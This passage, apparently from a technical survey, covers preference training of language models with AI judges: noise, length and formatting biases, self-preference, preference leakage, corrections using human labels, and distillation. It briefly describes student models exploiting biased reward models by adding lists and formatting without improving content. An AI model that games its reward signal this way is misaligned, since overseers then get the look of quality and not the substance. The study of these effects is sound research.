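The formula helps explain this pattern. Noise of 30% destroys 84% of the information, but a large dataset still has enough left. Noise of 40% leaves only 4% of the information, and 50% leaves none. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs from each prompt, and the summary data has about 93,000 training prompts. If they used them all, 45% noise would still leave the equivalent of about 3,700 clean pairs.

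The damage also depends on the data and the student. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets, which already contained errors. On UltraFeedback, this lowered the win rate of a student based on Mistral 7B from 90.6% to 82.7%. On Reddit summaries, the win rate of a student based on Llama 2 7B, measured against a different opponent, fell from 56.8% to 35.2%.

Gao and colleagues tried three types of noise, found no significant difference between them, and concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type does not. However, all three types were random:

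- flipping each label with a fixed probability
- making errors more likely when the two answers had similar scores, like a hesitant annotator
- adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing the two.

The team added three types of noise to imitate an imperfect reward model. None of them favoured either answer on average, whereas a real reward model that overrates long answers does so every time. The conclusion that the type of noise doesn't matter therefore cannot be extended to biased judges.

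### Why more data does not remove a bias

A judge might label every clear pair correctly but always pick the longer of two equally good answers. If 20% of pairs are ties in quality, and length is unrelated to quality in the rest, the longer answer wins all the ties and half the other pairs, or 60% overall. If the judge chose randomly on ties, the longer answer would win 50%. For each dataset size, the table gives the range that would cover the longer answer's share of wins in about 95% of datasets.

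| Pairs in the dataset | Coin toss on ties | Longer answer on ties |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40–60% | 50–70% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 57–63% |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 59–61% |

With 100 pairs, a student model could not reliably distinguish a judge that breaks ties at random from one that breaks them in favor of the longer response. With 10,000 pairs, the random choices average out and the preference for length is unmistakable. Checking the judge's agreement with people would not reveal this bias, because people have no consistent preference on ties. Either judge would match about half the human labels on ties and about 90% overall.

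DPO can turn this modest bias towards longer answers into a large change in behaviour. If length were all the student could learn from these pairs, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the student's odds of writing the longer answer over the shorter one would then be about 57 times the reference model's. Training usually moves the student in this direction but stops well short of that point.

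### Which biases judges have

People also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge is biased only if it favours length more than they do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in five languages, found that GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two small models favoured them about 2 points less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias towards wordiness in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as judges. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and judges' verdicts. That may be because many benchmark pairs have a clear right answer, which leaves less room for taste.

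Some judges prefer shorter answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, a small study of short Chinese essays, the judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdict was consistent. Judges also favor certain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, with 200 pairs per feature. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%.

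Evidence on position bias seems to conflict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that it has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far each judge's share of votes for the first position was from 50%, and found gaps from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with small and cheap models doing worst. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position after the answers were swapped on 46% of pairs in one dataset and 56% in another. Long answers are probably harder to compare. The measures also differ, since a judge that picks the first position on some pairs and the second on others can have a vote share near 50% and still often prefer a different answer when the order changes.

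Self-preference is harder to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant bias either way. These figures depend on the two scoring models correctly identifying answers of equal quality, and their scores correlated at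 only 0.66.

### How a judge's tastes reach the student

A reward model needs very few biased labels to learn a bias if nothing else in the data contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14% of the data) in which the answer with a list won raised this to 71.5%. Adding ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, adding about 500 pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

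Students trained against biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The effect was strongest when the student kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, because adding a list is easier than improving the content. A student trained this way showed about as much bias after its first 20,000 pairs as another did after training on a fixed set of 60,000. Extra data from a biased judge thus makes the bias more certain but not necessarily larger, while repeated training against the judge enlarges it.

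The same thing happens with biases that nobody planted. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a student trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on a simple rule that the larger model's answer is better. The student trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer. In the Chinese essay study, training made answers shorter. The student's median answer was 237 characters before training, though the prompt asked for about 300. Training on 89 pairs reduced the median to 151, and training on 240 pairs reduced it to 75. The second run also had more training steps, so the extra pairs may not be the only cause. Answers were still too short (a median of 121 characters) when the length difference within each pair was limited to 30 characters, because the judge also preferred a conversational style, which tends to be brief.

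A student can sometimes pick up tastes from the model giving feedback, even when they are unrelated to the task. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) report this with preference labels in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, and Kim and Choi (2026) found it in some settings with a judge's scores in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*.

### When the judge is also the evaluator

The judge described earlier, which picks the longer of two equally good answers, teaches a student to write longer answers that are no better than before. If the same judge then compares the trained student with the original, the student wins whenever their answers are equally good, and half of the other comparisons. When 20% of the comparisons are between equally good answers, the student's win rate is 60%. With an evaluator that had no length bias, it would be 50%.

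The Chinese essay study used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to label pairs and to evaluate students. The first student's win rate fell from 83% to 77% when the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 characters, though only 16 comparisons met that condition.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a wider version of this problem, in which an evaluator overrates a student because the student's training data came from the evaluator itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and had both teachers evaluate both students. Their leakage score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate, as judged by its own teacher, exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers.

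The score was 23.6% when students copied answers. For a student that averages 50%, this means a win rate of about 62% when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other model is. When GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs for DPO, the score was 5.2%, or about 53% against 47%. Labels therefore cause much less of this bias than copied answers do, but a five-point gap is still larger than most of the differences found in direct comparisons between students trained on AI labels and students trained on human labels.

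Switching to another version of the same model only partly solves the problem. With copied answers, the score was still 8.9% when models closely related to the two teachers evaluated them. Li and colleagues also found more leakage in smaller students, perhaps because small models pick up style and format more easily than content. An evaluator from a different developer avoids the direct link but may still have common biases, such as a preference for wordy answers.

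### Remedies that use no human labels

Position bias is the easiest to handle because researchers control the order of the answers, and randomising it turns the bias into noise. If position decides 20% of a judge's verdicts, half of those will be wrong, which gives 10% noise. By the formula, 10,000 labels are then worth 6,400 clean ones. Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders and dropping the contradictions would leave 8,000 clean labels, but it takes 20,000 calls to the judge. Using those calls to judge 20,000 different pairs once each, with the answers in random order, would give the equivalent of 12,800 clean labels. Under these assumptions, judging each pair twice makes better use of calls only if position decides more than half the verdicts, as it seems to for GPT-5.2 on some long answers. Judging twice is also better when pairs are scarce.

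For random noise, Chowdhury and colleagues propose a corrected loss, called robust DPO or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}} - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}}$ is the DPO loss for the label as given, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random flips, the combined loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. It would restore the 68% preference in the earlier example to 80%, but it cannot recover the information lost to the flips. Users also have to know or guess the flip rate.

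Liang and colleagues instead reduce the weight of pairs on which the student strongly disagrees with the label. At a margin of 3, their loss at its standard setting cuts the effect of a flipped label from about twenty times that of a correct one, as in ordinary DPO, to about 2.3 times. Their full method, ROPO, also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and adds new pairs in which the student's own answers count as the worse ones. GPT-4 evaluated the results:

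| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 56.8% | 35.2% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The UltraFeedback columns are for Mistral 7B and the summary columns for Llama 2 7B. The corrected loss helps a good deal in one case and hardly at all in the other, and it slightly worsens results when no flips are added. ROPO does far better on summaries, but it leads by 22 points even without added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels were already noisy. Another possible reason is that the new pairs train the student to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, and the test compares the student's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones.

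In a separate test on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering raised it to 88.1%. Adding the new pairs gave no further gain.

Another option is to keep only the pairs on which the judge is confident. According to the formula, discarding half of a dataset with 30% noise should help if noise in the remaining half falls below about 22%. Gao and colleagues found consistent gains from keeping pairs with at least 80% confidence, even though this removed more than half the data. Filtering helped with both types of noise that produce more errors on close pairs, but not with uniformly random flips. A threshold of 99% left too little data. Their test favored filtering because the confidence came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels. Filtering also offers little protection against bias, since a judge can be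 fully confident that the longer answer is better.

Developers need to identify a bias before they can reduce it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or lists. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair with such formatting removed the bias equally well, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

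Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. In the Chinese essay study, adding a small SFT term to the DPO loss raised the median length from 75 to 156 characters. This prevented the collapse, but in a direct comparison the student was only about as good as it had been after 89 pairs. These remedies all target biases that someone has already noticed. To find and correct others, researchers need some human labels to compare with the judge's.

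## How many human labels are still needed

The number of human labels a project needs depends on how often the AI judge and people disagree and on which pairs people check, so no fixed number of AI labels can replace one human label. A modest human sample can correct a large AI-labelled dataset if the judge and people disagree on 5% of pairs, but if they disagree on 40%, the AI labels may add almost nothing to the human ones.

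### Subtracting the judge's error

Mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled dataset does not remove a bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to measure the judge's error. Their method, debiased DPO, needs $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with both AI and human labels. It has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the $N$ AI-labelled pairs.
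2. On the $n$ pairs with both labels, compute the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human ones. The average difference estimates how far the judge's errors distort the loss.
3. Subtract that difference from the first loss and train the student on the result.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\Big]$$

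Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets. Otherwise, $w_i$ is larger for human-labelled pairs whose answers resemble those in the AI-labelled set.

The difference is zero when the two labels agree; otherwise it equals the student's margin for the answer that people prefer. In the earlier DPO example, the losses of 0.85 and 0.55 differ by the margin of 0.3. Each disagreement therefore pushes the student towards the human choice, equally hard however large the margin becomes. If the judge overrates long answers, most of these pushes favour shorter ones, and the student can learn to favour shorter answers in pairs that nobody checked.

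### What the error bound implies

Xia and colleagues prove that the student's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the student is and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The first term comes from the limited number of AI labels and the second from the limited number of human labels available to correct them. A third term appears if the weights $w_i$ are estimates.

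With human labels alone, the error would be on the order of $\sqrt{v/n}$. The factor $\nu$ has the same effect as dividing the number of human labels by $\nu$, so at 20% disagreement, $n$ human labels act like up to $5n$. The two terms are equal when $N = n/\nu$, which at the same disagreement rate means 100,000 AI labels for 20,000 human ones. With more AI labels than that, most of the remaining error comes from the shortage of human labels.

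This is an upper bound that leaves out constants, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how many human labels AI labels can replace. Even if the constants are equal, reaching $5n$ requires an unlimited supply of AI labels. With 20,000 human labels, for example, adding 100,000 AI labels gives the same bound as 25,000 human labels alone, and adding a million gives the same bound as about 58,000.

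The constants can matter a lot, as a simpler case shows. At the start of DPO, every label pushes the student equally hard towards one answer or the other, so the direction of the update is an average of labels equal to +1 or −1. If the answers are evenly matched, a human label has a variance of 1. The difference between a human and an AI label is 0 when they agree and 2 or −2 when they don't, so its variance is about $4\nu$ for a disagreement rate of $\nu$. With unlimited AI labels, $n$ human labels are then as informative as $n/(4\nu)$ human labels alone, a quarter of what the bound suggests. Above 25% disagreement, the corrected estimate is noisier than one that ignores the AI labels.

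Giving the AI labels less weight prevents this. Debiased DPO adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents this method with an adjustable weight on the AI predictions. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, and a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than with human labels alone. In the simple case, the best weight makes $n$ human labels as useful as $n/(4\nu(1-\nu))$ human labels used alone.

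| Disagreement | Ceiling suggested by the bound | Simple average, full weight | Simple average, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20n | 5.00n | 5.26n |
| 10% | 10n | 2.50n | 2.78n |
| 20% | 5n | 1.25n | 1.56n |
| 32% | 3.1n | 0.78n | 1.15n |
| 40% | 2.5n | 0.63n | 1.04n |

The 32% row matches the disagreement that Driss and colleagues found between Gemini 3 Flash and Arena users. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similar result on 5,360 comparisons where a model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. Adding weighted AI labels to a few hundred human ones improved the estimate only slightly. Filtering the AI labels by how likely they were to agree with people's helped much more.

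These rates are low because they are calculated without assuming anything about the judge's errors. If a team knew that the errors were random and affected 20% of labels, 100,000 AI labels would be as useful as 36,000 clean ones, without any human help. Some disagreement between the judge and people is also unavoidable, because people disagree with each other on some pairs.

### Tests of the correction

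Xia and colleagues first tested their method on a 125-million-parameter student that had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o mini's preferences stood in for human labels. The team flipped 40% of them at random to create the "AI" labels, then restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. A sentiment classifier compared each student's reviews with those of its SFT version. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels reached a win rate of 83.92%, debiased DPO reached 93.30%, and DPO on the original labels for all pairs reached 96.14%.

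The test provides little evidence about consistent bias, because the errors were random and an AI stood in for the human. It also didn't include a student trained only on the restored labels. About 5,000 of the roughly 25,000 pairs had true labels. At 40% noise, the other 20,000 carried only about as much information as 800 clean pairs, so a student that ignored them might have done just as well.

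Another experiment used a real weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to label pairs of dialogue answers. The much larger Qwen3-30B supplied the labels that stood in for human ones, and also evaluated the students. The two models agreed on 62.43% of pairs. Debiasing raised the win rate from 72.26% to 79.08%, while using the larger model's labels for every pair gave 83.70%. Debiasing therefore closed 60% of the gap, compared with 92% when the team randomly flipped labels on the same dialogue dataset. A real judge's errors seem harder to correct than random ones, although the two experiments also used different pairs and evaluators.

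Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the same kind of correction to image generators and include the missing comparison. They took 5,000 pairs of images, kept the human labels on 1,250 and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B label the rest. That judge agreed with people on roughly 80% of pairs. The table gives PickScore, an automatic rating from a model trained on human preferences, for two students:

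| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, 1,250 human labels worked as well as 5,000, a better rate than the simple average allows. The differences are small, though, and on a second dataset quadrupling the human labels barely helped either student, so the correction had little improvement to match. The experiments also used labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. Such labels should not help, and SDXL scored 22.57 both without them and when they were used with the correction. But SD1.5 rose to 21.90, so its gain cannot come entirely from information in the AI labels.

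Pham and colleagues then kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added more AI labels. Without the correction, SD1.5's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The correction kept extra AI labels from lowering the score, but adding more than the first few thousand produced almost no improvement.

### Checking the pairs the judge probably got wrong

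Debiased DPO estimates the judge's average error, so it needs a sample of human labels that is random or has known weights. Most of those labels only confirm the judge's. Xu and colleagues designed RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) to have people check the likely mistakes instead.

GPT-4o labels every pair, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model is trained on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs, and the method sorts them by margin, which is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other response. If most labels are right, the reward model learns the pattern they share, and labels that contradict it get small or negative margins.

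The sorted margins form a curve that drops steeply, flattens at a point called the elbow, and drops again from a point called the knee. RLTHF keeps the labels above the elbow as they are. At the very bottom of the curve, where the margins are as strongly negative as those above the elbow are positive, it flips the labels automatically. People check the pairs next to these, in the region after the knee, where GPT-4o's accuracy is lowest.

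Xu and colleagues then trained a new reward model on the checked pairs, each repeated four times, and on AI-labelled pairs a safe distance above the knee. The new model sorted the data again, and people checked another batch. These rounds used a random quarter of each dataset, and the last reward model then labelled the full dataset for DPO. In total, people labelled 6% of the 161,000 dialogue pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the 93,000 summary pairs (about 6,500).

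| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue, win rate over SFT | Summaries, win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with the same number of random human checks | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF also made up for a weaker judge. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 56.4% with GPT-4o mini's labels alone to 62.4%.

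Random checking closed about half the gap between GPT-4o and the human labels on dialogue. It is wasteful because, if a judge is right on 75% of pairs, three in four checks change nothing. RLTHF does better partly because it chooses better pairs to check, and partly because it repeats the checked pairs in the training data and removes doubtful AI labels. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of targeted checks raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to only 75.8% without repetition and removal, and to 87.7% with them. The random-checking baseline used neither step, so it doesn't show how well random checks would work with both.

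Debiased DPO also amplifies human labels. Pham and colleagues show that when people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the correction multiplies the difference between a human label and the AI's label by four. In both methods, human labels have little effect unless they count for more than AI labels.

### How a partly AI-labelled set beat an all-human one

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the labels in the two best training sets came from reward models rather than directly from people. One set contained human labels that the team had corrected with a reward model, so that every label matched that model's output. The other contained RLTHF's final labels. The experiment therefore in effect compares two reward models.

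Both reward models could average out random mistakes in their training labels. Xu and colleagues think RLTHF's reward model did better because RLTHF kept the most doubtful pairs out of the training data. Another possible reason is that some of GPT-4o's preferences remained in the labels and the evaluator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favored them.

RLTHF led the human set by 2.4 points on dialogue and 2.1 on summaries. These leads are about twice the standard error from 4,000 test prompts and come from single training runs, so it is safer to conclude that RLTHF matched the human set than that it did better. The 6–7% figure is also optimistic, because no new annotators took part and each simulated check returned the corrected label instead of the original one. Real annotators make mistakes, especially on hard pairs, so a project might need several people to check each one.

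### Which pairs to send to people

Researchers disagree about which comparisons are most useful for training a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the difference between two scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a 90:10 pair.

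*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this rule in a simulation that ranked 100 items. Matching items by $p(1-p)$ took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing gave a better ranking only after more than 17,500. However, the simulated annotators followed a fixed formula, and real people are least reliable when two answers are close. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends pairs with moderate differences in reward, spread widely across the data.

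An additional human label may not settle a contested question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from human feedback data, and the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

An LLM judge can be uncertain because people disagree about a case or because it lacks information about what they think. More labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with a small statistical model that learns from existing labels how far to trust the judge on each item. In one test, 100 annotators had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and GPT-5.6-terra predicted how their answers were divided. Each pair started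 with 0 to 10 human labels, and each selection method chose a tenth of the pairs for more labelling.

Choosing items by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by its total uncertainty. But picking the items with the fewest human labels worked about as well, so a project may not need the more elaborate method. The judge's stated confidence was not useful, since it averaged above 90 out of 100 even though the predictions missed by three times the unavoidable sampling error. When Lail asked the same model to predict rolls of weighted dice, its confidence averaged 91 when it had no information about the weighting and 15 when the description almost revealed the answer.

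Routing can also save money on judges. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a cheap reward model handles most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger model, with no people involved. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human-labelled pairs guide an AI judge as it labels similar ones, often at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of human annotation. Under that paper's budgeting recipe, money goes to human labels first and the rest to AI labelling.

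### A small judge trained on human labels

Human labels can also train the judge, which may be much smaller than the student. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained judges with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in several datasets. Each judge scored every answer, like an ordinary reward model, and labelled the remaining 70% of pairs. A larger student then learned from those pairs with DPO.

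The method gives each pair a weight based on the judge's confidence. If the judge's scores imply a probability $p$ that the better-scoring answer wins, the weight is $2(p - 0.5)$. A pair at 55% counts for 0.1 and a pair at 95% for 0.9. The table shows how often a separate reward model rated a student's answer above the SFT model's:

| Data | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, small judge | Qwen2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5 7B, small judge |
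|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpful | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

In a separate comparison, a student trained using a judge that had learned from 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% when all the labels were used. Students trained directly on the human-labelled fraction, without a judge, did worse at every fraction size Afzali and colleagues tried. The small judge therefore helps by extending a limited set of human labels to many more pairs.

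The result is surprising because these judges matched only 63–69% of held-out human labels, but many of the human labels may be wrong. Xu and colleagues' reward model disagreed with 25% of them in the same dialogue data. If all of those labels were random mistakes, a perfect judge would match only 75% of the labels, and one that matched 64% would be right on about 78% of pairs. The small judge would then be slightly more accurate than the labels it learned from, even before the weighting reduced the influence of its doubtful verdicts.

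The size of the advantage is uncertain, partly because each figure comes from one training run. Before DPO, each student also went through SFT on the answers that its own labels marked as preferred. The evaluation apparently compared the final student with that SFT version, so poorer labels could have produced a weaker opponent. The advantage also shrank with larger students. In a comparison on the same 70% of the dialogue pairs, the small judge's labels beat human ones by 9.9 points for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.8 points for one with 14 billion.

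## Learning from judgements compared with copying answers

A model that can judge answers can usually write them too, so a student can either copy a stronger model's answers through SFT or learn from its judgements of other answers. In the main experiment comparing the two, from 2024, copying worked at least as well. In later work, copying first and then training on comparisons gave a small further gain.

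### The case that feedback makes up for a weak teacher

Sharma and colleagues noticed that popular training recipes used a weaker model as the teacher than as the judge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Recipes such as Zephyr's train the student to copy GPT-3.5's answers, then train it on GPT-4's judgements.
2. The resulting students do much better than students that only copied GPT-3.5.
3. The second stage changes two things at once, because it introduces both preference training and a stronger model.
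4. If a student that only copies GPT-4's answers does just as well, the gain probably came from GPT-4, and the preference training was unnecessary.

To test this, they took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

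Some students were trained to copy one teacher's answers to all the prompts. The others copied answers to 10% of the prompts and were then trained with DPO on the remaining 90%, using a judge's choices between the teacher's answer and the student's own. Copying so few answers probably didn't hold these students back, since a Llama 7B student improved very little when it copied more than 10%. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, with the same judge as evaluator.

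Training on feedback from GPT-4 or Claude often raised the win rate by more than 10 points over copying GPT-3.5's answers. But for every base model, copying the judge's own answers worked as well as learning from its feedback, or better.

The most detailed figures are for Mistral 7B. After it was trained to copy GPT-3.5's answers, DPO on GPT-4's judgements raised its win rate by 14.4 points. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model, raised it by at most 3.4 points, though the team had little computing power for tuning PPO. Copying GPT-4's answers raised the win rate by about 20 points or slightly more.

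Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other models and ended at 45.0%, compared with 71.1% for Mistral 7B. To test whether poor answers in Llama's preference pairs were the cause, the team swapped the two models' pairs. Llama 7B reached 47.6% on Mistral's pairs, and Mistral 7B reached 68.5% on Llama's. Both changes are within the margin of error, so the difference seems to come from the models themselves.

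Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 as both teacher and judge. Students that copied 10% of its answers and then learned from its judgements did about as well as students that copied all of its answers. With Claude in both roles, a Llama 7B student did worse with feedback than with copying alone. They concluded that AI feedback helps mainly when the judge is stronger than the teacher.

### The limit set by the student's own answers

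Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student learned from 500,000 teacher answers. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labelled according to the true ranking. The copy trained on feedback improved on the original student but stayed well below the copy trained on the teacher's answers.

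The formula behind DPO helps explain why. Training multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose one answer has a reward 1 point higher than all the others, and $\beta = 0.1$. Its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the student originally writes that answer once in 1,000 attempts, training can raise its probability to about 96%, but only to about 1 in 45,000 if the student originally writes it once in a billion.

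In practice, the rarer answer would almost certainly not appear among the million answers in 500,000 pairs, so the judge could not prefer it. Copying avoids this problem because the teacher supplies the answer. A lower $\beta$ would allow larger changes, but the student could then exploit the reward model's mistakes.

This explains why GPT-4's judgements of weaker answers were less useful than its own answers, but not why feedback added so little when GPT-4 was also the teacher. Unlike the simulation, the real experiments put a teacher answer in every pair, because this produced better students than pairing two student answers. Both groups therefore had access to GPT-4's answers, and the experiment mostly compared two ways of learning from them.

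### How far the result reaches

Sharma and colleagues expected using GPT-4 as the evaluator to favour the students trained on feedback, since that feedback came from GPT-4's own preferences. It may instead have favoured the students trained to copy GPT-4's answers, because training on a judge's answers causes much more preference leakage (a judge's bias towards models trained on its outputs) than training on its preference labels. Some of copying's lead over feedback may therefore come from GPT-4 scoring answers in its own style more highly.

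The Zephyr experiments seem to contradict this result, since copying UltraFeedback's best answers lowered the MT-Bench score, while DPO on the same dataset raised it. However, those answers came from many models of very different quality, so copying them is a much weaker test than copying GPT-4 throughout.

Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim to AI feedback. With human data, preference training has repeatedly beaten SFT. They think this is because writing a detailed answer takes effort and knowledge, so annotators often write mediocre answers but can still recognise better ones.

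A strong language model has no such difficulty. Judging may even take more computation than answering, because the judge has to read two answers as well as the prompt. Whether judging or answering is cheaper now depends on the judge and the prices. Developers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, but a judge that reasons before deciding also writes a lot.

### When judgements can still win

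Judgements should be more useful than answers when a model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Suppose a stronger model solves 60% of a set of problems, while the student has a 40% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. If the student makes four independent attempts at each problem, a perfect judge could find a correct solution to about 87% of them, compared with the 60% that the stronger model could solve itself.

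A judge that guessed would pick a correct solution 40% of the time, so a real judge would have to achieve a little under half of the possible gain over guessing to match copying. In practice it would have to do better than that, because a student tends to fail the same problems repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues also point to evidence that language models are often better at answering than at telling good answers from bad ones.

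Judgements can also help when there is no stronger model to copy. Lee and colleagues improved a student using a judge no larger than the student, so introducing a stronger model late in training can't explain their gains. Their result doesn't show that feedback would work better than copying a stronger model.

A third case arises when the student is too small to reproduce the teacher's answers. For example, a teacher might answer 2 half the time and 8 half the time, while the student's answers can only form a single bell-shaped spread. Copying would centre the student on 5, an answer the teacher never gives. The student would do better to centre on either 2 or 8.

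In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem with ten possible outputs and a teacher whose answers formed several clusters. The student trained to copy the teacher spread its answers across the whole range, while a student trained on comparisons between its own answers and the teacher's concentrated on a region it could reach.

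### Copying first, then comparing

The method that Ye and colleagues built for language models is called generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. It is meant for "black-box" teachers, which give users their text but not their token probabilities. The team collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real conversations. GAD uses them in two stages:

1. The student copies the answers for one pass through the data. Meanwhile, a second model of the same size, the discriminator, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
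2. For two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator keeps training on the student's new answers.

No model judges quality during this process. The discriminator learns only to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator's score is

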